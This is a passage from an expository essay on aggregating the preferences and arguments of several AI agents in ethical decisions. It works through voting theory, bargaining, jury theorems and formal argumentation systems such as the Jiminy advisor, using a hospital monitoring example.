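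Relaxing unrestricted domain is more promising. Counting ties, three agents can rank three options in 2,197 ways, and a designer may know that many of these will not arise. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting works for an odd number of voters if their preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. A natural line for the monitor runs from silence to asking to warning, in order of how much each intrudes on the patient. The preferences of the patient's agent and the hospital's agent fit this line, but the compliance agent's do not, because it likes asking, the middle option, least. Rearranging the line would not help, because each option is some agent's last choice, so any option placed in the middle would cause the same problem.

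If the compliance agent came to regard asking as a partial safeguard and ranked it second, the cycle would disappear. Asking would beat both other options by two votes to one. The hospital's agent, the median voter on this line, likes asking best, and Black proved that the median voter's favourite always wins when preferences are single-peaked. The agents would have to agree on what the choice is about, but not on what to do. Some political theorists hope that discussion makes people's preferences more single-peaked by drawing attention to one shared dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence from deliberative opinion polls as consistent with this, but says more empirical work is needed.

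### Strategic voting

The discussion so far has assumed that agents vote honestly. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed a conjecture that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting, in which a voter gets a better result by misstating its preferences. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the result in 1975. *Strategic Manipulation* (Endriss, 2013) states the theorem for rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options, any of which can win. Such a rule must be a dictatorship if it never rewards a voter for lying.

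In the knockout vote, an agent can get a better result by voting dishonestly. Suppose the first round is between silence and asking, and the winner then faces warning. If every agent votes honestly, warning wins, which is the worst result for the patient's agent. If the patient's agent instead votes for asking, even though silence is its favourite, asking wins the first round and then beats warning. The compliance agent gets its last choice and cannot prevent this by changing its own vote.

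Gibbard derived his result from a broader theorem about "game forms", which are games without values attached to their outcomes. Only a trivial game form guarantees that every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A scripted negotiation is a game form if the agents' moves determine the outcome, and so is a debate scored by a fixed formula. Replacing the ballot with a more elaborate procedure therefore does not by itself prevent strategic manipulation.

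The theorem shows that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, but not how often this happens or how easily a voter can tell when it will work. Human voters rarely know everyone else's ranking, but an artificial agent may be able to read the other agents' published settings and quickly calculate its best vote. On the other hand, a hospital can inspect an agent's code for strategic voting, whereas an election authority has no comparable way to check its voters. When critics pointed out that Borda's method rewarded strategic voting, he is said to have answered that he meant it for honest people. Designers could build agents that report their rankings honestly, but an operator could still seek an advantage by giving an agent a strategically chosen ranking from the start, which the agent would then report truthfully.

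If the system picks one of the three agents at random, with equal probability, and adopts its first choice, no agent can gain by lying, but the patient's confidentiality then depends on the draw. A better method is available when preferences are single-peaked. Each agent names its favourite point on an agreed line, and the system adopts the median. If an agent lies about its favourite, any change this makes to the result moves it further from the agent's true favourite.

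### The discursive dilemma

The agents could vote on reasons as well as on the verdict. Suppose they all accept that a warning is right exactly when the danger is serious and serious danger justifies breaking confidence. The group's judgements are then inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion, because only the compliance agent accepts both premises.

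Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and give a more extreme example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim wins a majority although nobody supports giving up the rise.

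List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, the conjunction of the two, and its negation. Everyone's judgements must be complete (for each proposition, accepting either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed, which means accepting whatever follows from the judgements already made. The theorem states that no method of combining the judgements always gives the group a set with these same properties while also satisfying three conditions:

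- Universal domain: the method accepts every combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on individuals' judgements about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to the monitoring agents only if the hospital agent's doubt counts as a "no". That agent regards the danger as "not yet shown", which is weaker than judging that there is no serious danger, but List and Pettit's definition of completeness does not allow suspended judgement.

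Designers can avoid the impossibility result by weakening systematicity. Under the premise-based method, the agents vote on the two premises and the system draws the conclusion, so it warns the physician and can explain why. Under the conclusion-based method, the agents reason separately and vote only on the verdict. The system then gives no warning, but it has no collective reason for this, because the two agents who oppose the warning do so for different reasons. List and Pettit point out that the system could also keep the majority's verdict and reject one of the premises. It might hold that since a warning would be wrong, even serious danger does not justify disclosure. People can also disagree about which propositions are the premises. An agent built around confidentiality, for example, may start from the wrongness of disclosure and reason backwards.

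The premise-based method is easier to manipulate in this case. The patient's agent believes the danger is serious but cares mainly about preventing disclosure. If it denies the danger, the majority on that premise flips and the warning fails. Under the conclusion-based method, it already votes against the warning, so it gains nothing by lying. A system that publishes reasons therefore also gives agents a motive to misstate them.

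Another solution is to weaken the completeness requirement. List and Pettit report that a group's accepted judgements stay consistent if each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, where *k* is the number of propositions and a proposition and its negation count as one. The three monitoring agents vote on three propositions, so each judgement needs the support of more than two-thirds of them, which means all three. They don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the group would have no view and the default would apply.

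Weakening anonymity means giving one member the power to settle the inconsistency, perhaps subject to appeal. Weakening universal domain means relying on the agents' judgements to fit a pattern that avoids inconsistency. One sufficient pattern is that the agents can be arranged in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The three monitoring agents cannot be arranged this way, because each is alone in its judgement on one proposition and would have to be at an end of the row, which has only two ends. A worse blood-sugar reading would remove the inconsistency by convincing the hospital's agent that the danger is serious. All three would then accept that proposition, and the same two agents would accept both the principle and the warning.

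### Scores and the Nash product

Rankings omit how much each agent cares. Suppose the agents score the options out of 10. The scores are invented, like the numbers in the earlier bargain between patient and hospital, but they fit the rankings above.

| | S | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's agent | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Hospital's agent | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Compliance agent | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | 18 | **20** |
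| Product, all fallbacks at 0 | 40 | **120** | 90 |
| Product, compliance agent's fallback at 1 | 30 | 60 | **81** |

The sum selects warning because one strong preference can now outweigh two weak ones. Asking still beats warning in a plain vote, but the two agents that prefer asking gain only 5 points and 1 point from it, while the compliance agent loses 8. Summing also rules out cycles, because it gives each option a single number.

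However, adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same for every agent. If the patient's agent reported the same preferences on a scale up to 20, the totals would be 25 for silence, 24 for asking and 21 for warning, so silence would win because of a change of units. Arrow left strengths of preference out of his framework because he thought there was no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that using scores avoids the impossibility only if they can be compared between people.

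Designers could ask the agents for grades instead of quantities. Median grading ranks each option by its middle grade, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it as a way around Arrow's theorem. If the scores above are grades, the medians are 4 for silence, 6 for asking and 9 for warning. The method requires no addition, but the agents must still mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

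John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a solution that does not compare people's units at all. For each outcome, take what every party gains over its fallback point, multiply the gains together, and choose the outcome with the largest product. For three parties this means maximising

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)(u₃ − d₃)

where *u* is a party's score for the outcome and *d* is its score for a failure to agree. Outcomes that leave any party below its fallback are not eligible. Nash started with two bargainers, and the result extends to more. He proved that this is the only solution that never wastes a possible improvement for everyone, treats identically placed parties identically, ignores changes of scale, and does not change when options that would have lost anyway drop out.

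Doubling all of one agent's scores and its fallback doubles every product, so the order of the products stays the same. Adding 5 to all of its scores and its fallback leaves the products unchanged, because the agent's gains stay the same. This property, called scale invariance, comes from measuring every option against a third outcome, the fallback. Arrow's independence condition does not allow that comparison.

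With every fallback at zero, asking again has the highest product. The product favours balanced outcomes, and warning scores lower because the patient's agent gives it only 1 point. But scale invariance does not prevent agents from lying about their scores. If the compliance agent lowered its score for asking from 2 to 1, the product for asking would fall to 60 and warning would win with 90.

The table compares only the three pure options, but Nash's proof assumes that the parties can also agree on lotteries over them. If they could, the largest product of expected scores would be about 212, from a lottery with a 49 per cent chance of warning the physician, a 28 per cent chance of asking again and a 23 per cent chance of staying silent. Few patients would accept such a lottery over their medical confidentiality. Without lotteries, Nash's proof no longer shows that the parties must use the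 product, which is then one reasonable rule among several.

A small change in the compliance agent's fallback reverses the decision. If the fallback rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because hospital policy now lets the agent file a report when talks fail, the warning has the highest product. The switch happens at a fallback of about 0.59. The agent gets more of what it wants because it has less to lose from a breakdown, even though the patient's health and the case for confidentiality are unchanged.

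The fallback therefore needs its own moral justification. A fallback of zero again represents a hospital that withdraws the monitor. If the fallback is instead one of the three options, that option remains, as silence did in the bargain between patient and hospital. No option is better than another for all the agents, so at least one agent would lose from any change, and whoever makes an option the fallback has also chosen the outcome.

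Which agents are included matters as much. Gauthier's theory would exclude the compliance agent because it has nothing of its own at stake. Without it, the sums are 11, 16 and 10 and the products are 10, 60 and 9, so both methods select asking again, whereas the sum selected the warning when the compliance agent was included.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem treats the agents as judges who are trying to find the right answer, whereas votes and bargains treat them as parties with something to gain or lose. The theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each judge is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and that whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are, given the true state of affairs. Under these assumptions, the majority in an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than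 a single judge, and the probability that it is right approaches one as the group grows.

With three judges who are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If independent judges are each right with probability *p* = 0.7, a majority vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time with five judges and 92.2 per cent with eleven. If each judge is worse than chance, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. With *p* = 0.4, a majority vote of three judges is right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single judge.

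The benefit of majority voting depends on the agents judging independently. If the three agents always give the same answer, the majority is right with probability 0.7, and the second and third agents add nothing. If they copy one another half the time and judge independently otherwise, that probability rises to 0.742. Even agents built on different language models may share mistakes if the models learned from similar text. Shared evidence also limits accuracy. If all three agents read one blood-sugar sensor and it gives a misleading reading, adding more agents to the vote will not correct it.

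The jury theorem also helps compare the two ways to resolve the discursive dilemma. Suppose each agent judges each premise independently and is right with probability 0.7. The table gives the probability that the group reaches the right decision.

| Which premises are true | Right decision | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Warn | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Only one | Do not warn | 0.831 | 0.886 |
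| Neither | Do not warn | 0.953 | 0.977 |

The premise-based method catches more of the cases that call for a warning, but it also raises more false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed emergency worse than a breach of confidence therefore has a reason to prefer this method, besides the explanation it provides.

These calculations assume that an objectively correct answer exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, identify as the main metaphysical assumption of all such results. This assumption is fairly safe for the medical part of the question of whether the danger is serious, but much less safe for whether serious danger justifies breaking confidence. If there is no moral fact of the matter, an agent cannot be right about it 70 per cent of the time, and the theorem does not apply.

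Even if there are moral facts, nobody has an agreed set of correct answers to check whether an agent does better than chance. Factual questions can raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Franz Dietrich that evidence can never support Condorcet's two assumptions at the same time, even when both are true. A designer might reasonably use a majority of independent estimates for the medical question and settle the confidentiality rule another way.

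### Ethical constraints and learned voters

Aggregation can also select an option that no agent should carry out, if enough agents want it. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) proposes preventing this by building ethical principles into the decision procedure. The short paper sets out a research plan and reports no results.

Greene and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which nothing may override, from soft constraints, which may be broken if doing so does enough good overall. For uncertain situations they add chance constraints, which limit the probability of breaking an ethical rule. A chance constraint might let the monitor stay silent only while the probability of serious harm is below 5 per cent. Instead of simply adding up preferences, they would use a "fusion" of preferences, values and principles. They also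 suggest dividing the work among agents, so that some apply simple rules, others make limited cost-benefit calculations, and a higher-level process learns which to rely on. They model this on human moral judgement, which they describe as using separate brain systems in a similar way.

They leave open whether a principle could be treated as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent. The monitoring case suggests a reason against this, because the other agents could outvote the dummy, whereas a hard constraint would remove the option before the vote. With only two options left, the agents can hold a majority vote without cycles or any reason to lie. But the choice of constraint then determines the winner. Forbidding silence makes asking win, forbidding asking makes warning win, and forbidding warning makes silence win. The people who write the constraints have as much power as those who set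 the order of a knockout vote, and should have to defend their choice in the same way.

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working proof of concept for a different problem, how a self-driving car should act when it cannot avoid harming someone. The system did not control any cars. They used the answers of about 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine survey. For each respondent, they fitted a statistical model that predicts which of two outcomes the person would choose. They averaged these models into a single model, and the system chose whichever option the modelled population would elect. Under the kind of model they used, the Borda count and several other well-known rules pick the same winner. This avoids the cycles and the conflicting results from different rules by restricting the preferences that voters can have, but it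 assumes that real people's preferences fit the model.

Later work moved from the general public to people with a stake in the decision. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped build models of their own judgements, and the models then voted by Borda count on where each donation should go. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues extended the case for explicit voting rules to the training of language models. These systems suit decisions that recur often and affect many people in similar ways, but are less suited to the monitoring case because one patient's refusal today would have almost no effect on an average of earlier answers.

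Other researchers have taken up the question that Greene and colleagues raised. *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences* (2023) suggests that applying ethical principles may help combine people's conflicting value preferences more fairly. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a principle lets a system explain its choice by citing the reasons behind the principle, but it still treats how to apply such principles among many agents as an open question.

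## Formal systems that weigh the agents' arguments

Formal argumentation, a branch of logic-based AI, takes into account the agents' reasons, which a vote on the verdict discards. The agents submit arguments, a program identifies which ones conflict, and a fixed rule determines which can be accepted together.

### Arguments as a graph

Most of these systems build on definitions that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argumentation framework is a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. What the arguments claim matters only for drawing the arrows. The definitions, as *The Jiminy Advisor* restates them, are short:

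- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in the set attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if some member of the set attacks each of that argument's attackers.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. It is a complete extension if it also contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains.

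The monitoring case starts with three arguments. The patient's agent argues against a warning because the patient refused disclosure and no danger justifies breaking confidence (P). The compliance agent argues for a warning because the danger is serious and justifies breaking confidence (C). The hospital's agent objects that nobody has shown the danger to be serious (H). P and C attack each other, and H attacks C.

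No argument attacks H, so H belongs to the grounded extension. H also defends P by attacking P's only attacker. The grounded extension is therefore {H, P}, and the monitor gives no warning. The hospital's agent has in effect defended an argument whose moral principle it rejects.

Now suppose a worse blood-sugar reading provides a fourth argument, R, that the danger is serious. R attacks H, and no argument attacks R. The grounded extension shrinks to {R}, and there are two preferred extensions, {R, P} and {R, C}. This settles the factual dispute but not the moral one, since the graph contains no reason to choose between P and C.

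There is always exactly one grounded extension, and a program can compute it efficiently, but it often contains no recommendation. Preferred extensions accept as many arguments as possible, but there may be several.

Repeating an argument doesn't change the outcome in such a graph. If the patient's side added nine agents that all submitted P, there would still be two preferred extensions, one with all the copies of P and one with C. A new objection can change the outcome, however. An agent that claims the sensor may be faulty attacks R, and unless another agent replies, that single attack restores H and blocks the warning. Because Dung's definitions give every attack full force, an agent has more reason to invent objections than to recruit supporters.

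### The smart home and its order of values

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, apply these definitions to a house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal where the family lives. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. Four arguments come from the parents, the child, the manufacturer and the law, and a fifth comes from the house's own observations.

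| Argument | Source | Claim | Values it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Do not call the police, because this is bad behaviour for the parents to deal with | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Call the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not call the police, because the company should treat its customers well and protect their privacy | Good to consumers, privacy |
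| D | Child | If the smoking is for medical purposes, it does not count as illegal | None |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | None |

The arguments attack one another in three ways. A and B rebut each other because they have opposite conclusions, as do B and C. D undercuts B by attacking the inference from the child's smoking to illegality, not the premise that the child is smoking. E undermines D by contradicting its assumption of a medical purpose. Since no argument attacks E, D fails, and the two preferred extensions are {B, E} and {A, C, E}. Only the first leads to a call to the police.

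To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They also need a "lifting" principle to extend this ranking from single values to sets of values, and they consider two. Under the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. Under the elitist principle, the first set is at least as good if the second contains a value that every value in the first matches or outranks.

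The extension {B, E} promotes health and legality, while {A, C, E} promotes every value except legality. Legality ranks above every value that {A, C, E} promotes, so the democratic principle selects {B, E} and the house calls the police. The elitist principle produces a tie, because both extensions promote health, the lowest-ranked value.

When the values are ranked in a single line, as they are here, the democratic principle compares the highest value in each set and the elitist principle compares the lowest. Despite its name, the democratic principle lets one value outweigh any number of lower-ranked ones. If legality and responsibility swapped ranks, the house would not call the police, even with the same arguments, attacks and observations. Under the elitist principle, the family's side wins outright only if legality ranks last of the six values.

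Whoever sets the value order therefore decides the case in advance, from outside the argument. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply such orders when they approve products for sale. They add that users might set the order themselves for a system that cannot do much harm, such as a smart home as opposed to an aircraft autopilot. A family could then rank its own responsibility above legality, while a public authority might do the reverse.

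Liao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the order may require another layer of argument. They also mention that if the manufacturer's and the law's norms are submitted first, a user who has read them may be able to write norms that take unfair advantage of them.

The house can explain its decision by listing which arguments failed and why. D failed because the observation contradicted it, which is an informative reason. A and C failed because B attacks them and is accepted. But in the other extension, B fails because A and C attack it and are accepted, so the same kind of explanation would also fit the opposite decision. An honest explanation therefore has to mention that someone ranked legality first.

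Designers could replace the ranking with numbers. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to Reason about Ethical Principles and Actions* (2025) assigns weights to arguments and derives the weights of attacks from them. Numbers make it possible for several moderate considerations to outweigh a strong one, which the democratic principle does not allow. But the weights, like the ranking, need a source, and changing them can change the outcome. If an attack succeeded only when the attacker weighed more than its target, weights of 6 for the compliance agent's argument and 5 for the patient's would produce a warning, while raising the patient's to 7 would prevent it.

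### Ranking the stakeholders last

The journal version of *The Jiminy Advisor*, which Liao and van der Torre's group published in 2023, uses no general ranking of values or stakeholders, because people may never agree on one. Its method is designed to resolve as much of a disagreement as possible before ranking any stakeholders.

Each stakeholder contributes a normative system, a set of rules of three kinds. A constitutive norm defines what counts as what. For example, a blood-sugar reading below a certain level counts as serious danger. A regulative norm specifies what ought to happen in a given situation, such as a warning when there is serious danger. A permissive norm creates an exception. In one of the paper's examples, a duty of confidentiality has an exception for clients who threaten themselves or others.

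The program first checks whether the situation is morally sensitive, meaning that the known facts satisfy all the conditions of at least one constitutive or regulative norm. If they don't, the agent carries on with its ordinary programming. If they do, the program works out what each stakeholder's norms require on their own and looks for a moral dilemma, which is a pair of incompatible obligations that both survive in some extension. When there is a dilemma, it goes through up to three stages of resolution:

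1. It relates the stakeholders' arguments by putting them all in one graph and adding the attacks between them.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, so that a single argument can use norms from more than one of them.
3. It ranks the stakeholders, using rules that depend on the context. Such a rule might place the law above the user in a life-threatening situation.

The paper's main example is a smart speaker whose recordings reveal a threat to many lives. The user's norms require the speaker to protect privacy, but also to report grave dangers to the authorities. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. The law requires the manufacturer's devices to be lawful and companies doing business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The table shows which obligations are compatible after each step.

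| Step | Compatible sets of obligations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | Law: obey the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect without permission |
| Arguments related | Collect without permission and report the threat; or protect privacy |
| Norms combined | Obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR; or collect without permission and report; or protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
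| Stakeholders ranked | Obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR |

Combining the norms increased the number of conflicting pairs of obligations from two to five. One of the manufacturer's norms is that registration in Norway counts as doing business there. Together with the law's norm about such businesses, this produced an argument for following the GDPR that neither stakeholder could have built alone. The context rules then ranked the law above the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and above the user because the speaker had found a danger. Without a danger, the user would have ranked above the law.

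In a variant of the example, the law permits businesses in Norway not to protect users' privacy, instead of requiring them to follow the GDPR. The second stage then resolves everything without a ranking of the stakeholders, and the speaker reports the threat and obeys the law. This works because a permission always defeats an obligation in the program, on the view that permissions encode exceptions.

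A drawback of that priority is that a permission from the lowest-ranked stakeholder defeats an obligation from the highest, because the ranking of stakeholders in the third stage applies only between arguments of the same type. A manufacturer that wanted to weaken a privacy rule would do better to write an exception to it than a competing duty. The main safeguard is that all the norms are public, so the other stakeholders can object.

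The monitoring case shows why combining norms is useful and why stopping before that step is risky. Suppose the patient's norms require confidentiality after a refusal, the compliance norms require a warning when there is serious danger, and only the hospital's norms define serious danger. The patient has refused, and a reading falls below the hospital's limit. Taken separately, the hospital's norms only classify the reading, and the compliance norms produce no obligation because they do not classify it. The only obligation is to keep the confidence, so the program finds no dilemma and could stop there. Once it combines the norms, the hospital's definition and the compliance rule together support a warning, which creates a dilemma because the patient's norms still require confidentiality.

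A context rule could then favour the warning if the patient does not answer. The rule would have to rank both the hospital and the compliance office above the patient, since both contributed to the argument for the warning. Under the paper's definition, an argument gains priority only if every stakeholder behind it outranks every stakeholder behind its rival, excluding stakeholders who contributed to both.

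The outcome may therefore depend on how many levels the program completes. *The Jiminy Advisor* accepts that the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next, and proposes that self-driving cars use the best recommendation available when a deadline arrives. For sensitive applications, it suggests that stakeholders might agree to stop at the first level without a dilemma, to avoid favouring anyone unnecessarily. In the monitoring case, that policy would keep the physician uninformed, because a missing definition hides the conflict in the first comparison. The paper acknowledges that higher levels generally give better recommendations.

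The context rules decide the hardest cases, and the paper assumes that someone supplies them. One protection against self-serving use is that the program has to settle disputed classifications without the ranking, so a stakeholder cannot claim priority based on a description of the situation that has lost to another stakeholder's. If the ranking leaves several incompatible extensions, the program can let the agent choose freely or pass on obligations from a group of extensions that do not conflict. A short version of *The Jiminy Advisor* adds that designers can prepare a final default for such cases, since they know the sensitive scenarios in advance.

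According to the short version of the paper, settling every known scenario before deployment would not replace the program, because stakeholders change during a system's life. For example, a hospital may replace its compliance office's rules or add a clinic. The program can take in the new norms and record who supported which decision.

### An adjudicator for conflicting reports

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, object to treating arguments as mere points in a graph. They want a machine to be able to check every step within an argument, as it would a mathematical proof. Their adjudicator receives reports from other agents and tests a proposed action against an ethical principle that its designers chose beforehand.

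In their example the principle is the doctrine of double effect, which says when an agent may do something that has both good and bad effects. The action must meet five conditions:

1. It is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a set positive amount.
3. The agent intends only the good effects.
4. The agent does not intend any of the bad effects.
5. The bad effects are not the means of achieving the good ones.

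A NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using a former hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. It is considering destroying the building, but civilians may be inside. Bringsjord and colleagues treat four of the conditions as settled, so the decision depends on the second. The squad's drones and radar disagree about whether that condition holds.

The adjudicator can believe a claim at four levels of strength. At level 1, it believes that at least one other agent believes the claim. At level 2, it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than withholding judgement. At level 3, it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than believing the opposite. At level 4, it believes that every agent believes the claim. Other things being equal, a belief is more reasonable if more agents hold it.

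The claim in this case is that the second condition fails, so that the squad should not destroy the building. The reports arrive one at a time:

| Report | Strength of belief that the condition fails |
|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person both inside and not inside, which counts as withholding judgement | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
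| The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees through a window that they are civilians with a car engine | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that the doctrine does not permit the attack. This is the right result given the final report, but the reasoning is less reassuring. The two reports that prevail contradict each other, because the high-altitude drone found the building empty and the repaired drone saw two men in it. The high-altitude drone was wrong, yet its report still supports the correct side. If the squad had replaced it with a second radar that repeated the first one's mistake, two reports would have supported the attack's benefit and one would have opposed it.

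The agents in this example disagree about what is in the building, and none of them rejects the principle of double effect. The adjudicator therefore resolves a factual dispute under one fixed principle, partly by counting how many agents take each side. Counting may be reasonable for sensors with independent faults, as Condorcet's jury theorem suggests, but it is harder to defend when the agents disagree about ethics.

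The patient's agent in the monitoring case would probably dispute the first condition, arguing that breaking a confidence is wrong in itself. Agents in the formal system can report on any condition, so the adjudicator could consider this objection, but it would then weigh a moral claim by the number of agents that accept it. An adjudicator that counted reports condition by condition might also approve a warning that most of the agents oppose, as premise-based voting can.

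Bringsjord and colleagues expected readers to object that Arrow's theorem rules out such an adjudicator. They reply that the theorem concerns agents that only express preferences, whereas their agents also make claims and argue for them. They accept that the adjudicator has roughly the power of Arrow's dictator, but describe it as a "benevolent dictator" or "philosopher king" that takes the other agents' arguments into account. They respond similarly to impossibility results about combining judgements, saying that a judge may set aside one agent's claim when another has the better argument for a rival claim.

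The first reply is stronger. A rule that considers the quality of arguments does use information that Arrow's theorem leaves out, but the example uses little of it, because the four levels of belief depend on which agents believe what. The second reply contains a larger concession than necessary, because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, and an outside adjudicator with no preference of its own is closer to being the voting rule itself.

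The system was also not yet ready for use when Bringsjord and colleagues described it. They had implemented only part of the reasoning in their theorem-proving software, and they assumed that the robots could already translate what they sensed into logical statements, which is the step that fails when a robot mistakes a car engine for a weapon.

### Choosing and repairing the rules

Agents could instead argue about which moral theory should govern them. *Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) defines a moral theory as a set of rules and an order of priority among them. A program can use an argumentation framework to find which of a theory's conclusions stand, then add up their value to each agent. In each round of a dialogue, agents propose theories and a choice rule selects one. The dialogue ends when no agent proposes another theory.

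One example used to compare choice rules is about taxes and involves a high earner on a salary, someone who is rich because of tax evasion, and a low earner. The agents consider three alternatives to the present system. The strict plan punishes evasion severely and pays subsidies to low earners. The mild plan also pays subsidies but cuts prison terms for tax fraud from five years to three. The third is an amnesty for evaders.

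| Theory | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Strict plan | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Mild plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Amnesty | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A rule that maximises the total selects the strict plan. The maximin rule, which selects the plan whose worst-off person fares best, chooses the mild plan because the tax evader is the worst-off person under the strict one. A rule usually associated with concern for the poor therefore protects a criminal from punishment in this case.

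According to Governatori and colleagues, the Pareto rule selects the amnesty. But they define a theory as Pareto optimal if no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and all three proposals meet that definition. The amnesty stands out only when the proposals are compared with the present system, because it is the only one that makes nobody worse off. Using the rule this way gives the present system a special status, like that of a fallback point in bargaining, and this status benefits the evader.

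Governatori and colleagues also state that if the current theory always remains among the candidates, a dialogue under the Pareto rule ends with a theory that is Pareto optimal among all those proposed. The tax figures give a counterexample. Suppose the candidates in the first round are the present system, the strict plan and the amnesty, and the strict plan is selected. In the second round, the only candidates are the strict plan and the present system, and the present system is selected. The rule allows both choices because each rejected candidate would have made somebody worse off than the selected one. The dialogue then ends with the present system, although the amnesty would have helped the evader and harmed nobody. The equivalent claims for the total and maximin rules hold because those rules rank all theories on a single scale.

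Agents can thus use such a dialogue to choose a moral theory, but somebody has to choose the rule for making that choice before the dialogue begins. In the monitoring case, the hospital might prefer to maximise the total, while the patient might prefer maximin.

Sometimes the agents can keep most of their rules. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, assume that people state rules too broadly and would accept exceptions if someone pointed them out. In their example, a police robot finds a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity, and another's is to call the parents if a child is responsible. They agree that the robot should not do both.

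The method follows the legal principle that a specific law overrides a general one. It leaves the rule about children unchanged and narrows the general one, so that the robot calls the police about illegal activity by an adult. It finds "adult" in a shared list of categories that exclude "child". If that list also contains "teenager", the algorithm adds a second version of the rule, and the robot calls the police about teenagers too.

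A successful repair, which Ozaki and colleagues call a common ground, must meet six requirements. The resulting rules must be coherent, and they must be equivalent to the original rules if those were already coherent. No result may directly oppose a stakeholder's recommendation. Every rule must derive from some stakeholder's rule, and part of each stakeholder's rule must remain. Finally, the rules must not include irrelevant conditions, such as calling the police only when the robot's battery is low.

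Ozaki and colleagues prove that if the rules contain no redundancies, circular chains or true conflicts, a common ground exists and their algorithm finds it in a reasonable time. If any one of these restrictions is dropped, a common ground may not exist. A true conflict arises when there is no suitable exception to add, for instance when one rule is to call the police about illegal activity and another is to call the parents about it. The method then returns the question to the stakeholders so they can consider whether they have overlooked an exception.

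This approach suits part of the monitoring case well. Suppose one rule is to keep the patient's information confidential if the patient refuses disclosure, and another is to warn the physician if the patient refuses and is confused. The repair limits the first rule to lucid patients who refuse, which is close to the principle that Scanlon's test supported.

But the method checks two rules for conflict only when the conditions of one guarantee those of the other. "If the patient refuses, stay silent" and "if the danger is serious, warn" count as coherent because neither condition implies the other. Yet both rules apply to a patient who refuses while in serious danger. The hospital would need to look for such combinations itself, or leave them to a program like the Jiminy advisor that examines each situation as it arises.

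### Explanations and the cost of written norms

These systems can give a patient a more detailed explanation than a vote count. If the monitor warns the physician, the system in *The Jiminy Advisor* can identify the reading that started the process, the hospital norm that classified it as serious danger, the compliance norm that required a warning, and the context rule that placed these above the patient's refusal. It can also show why the monitor gave a warning instead of staying silent, which is the comparison people usually want. The patient can challenge any of these steps, for example by showing that the reading came from a badly fitted sensor.

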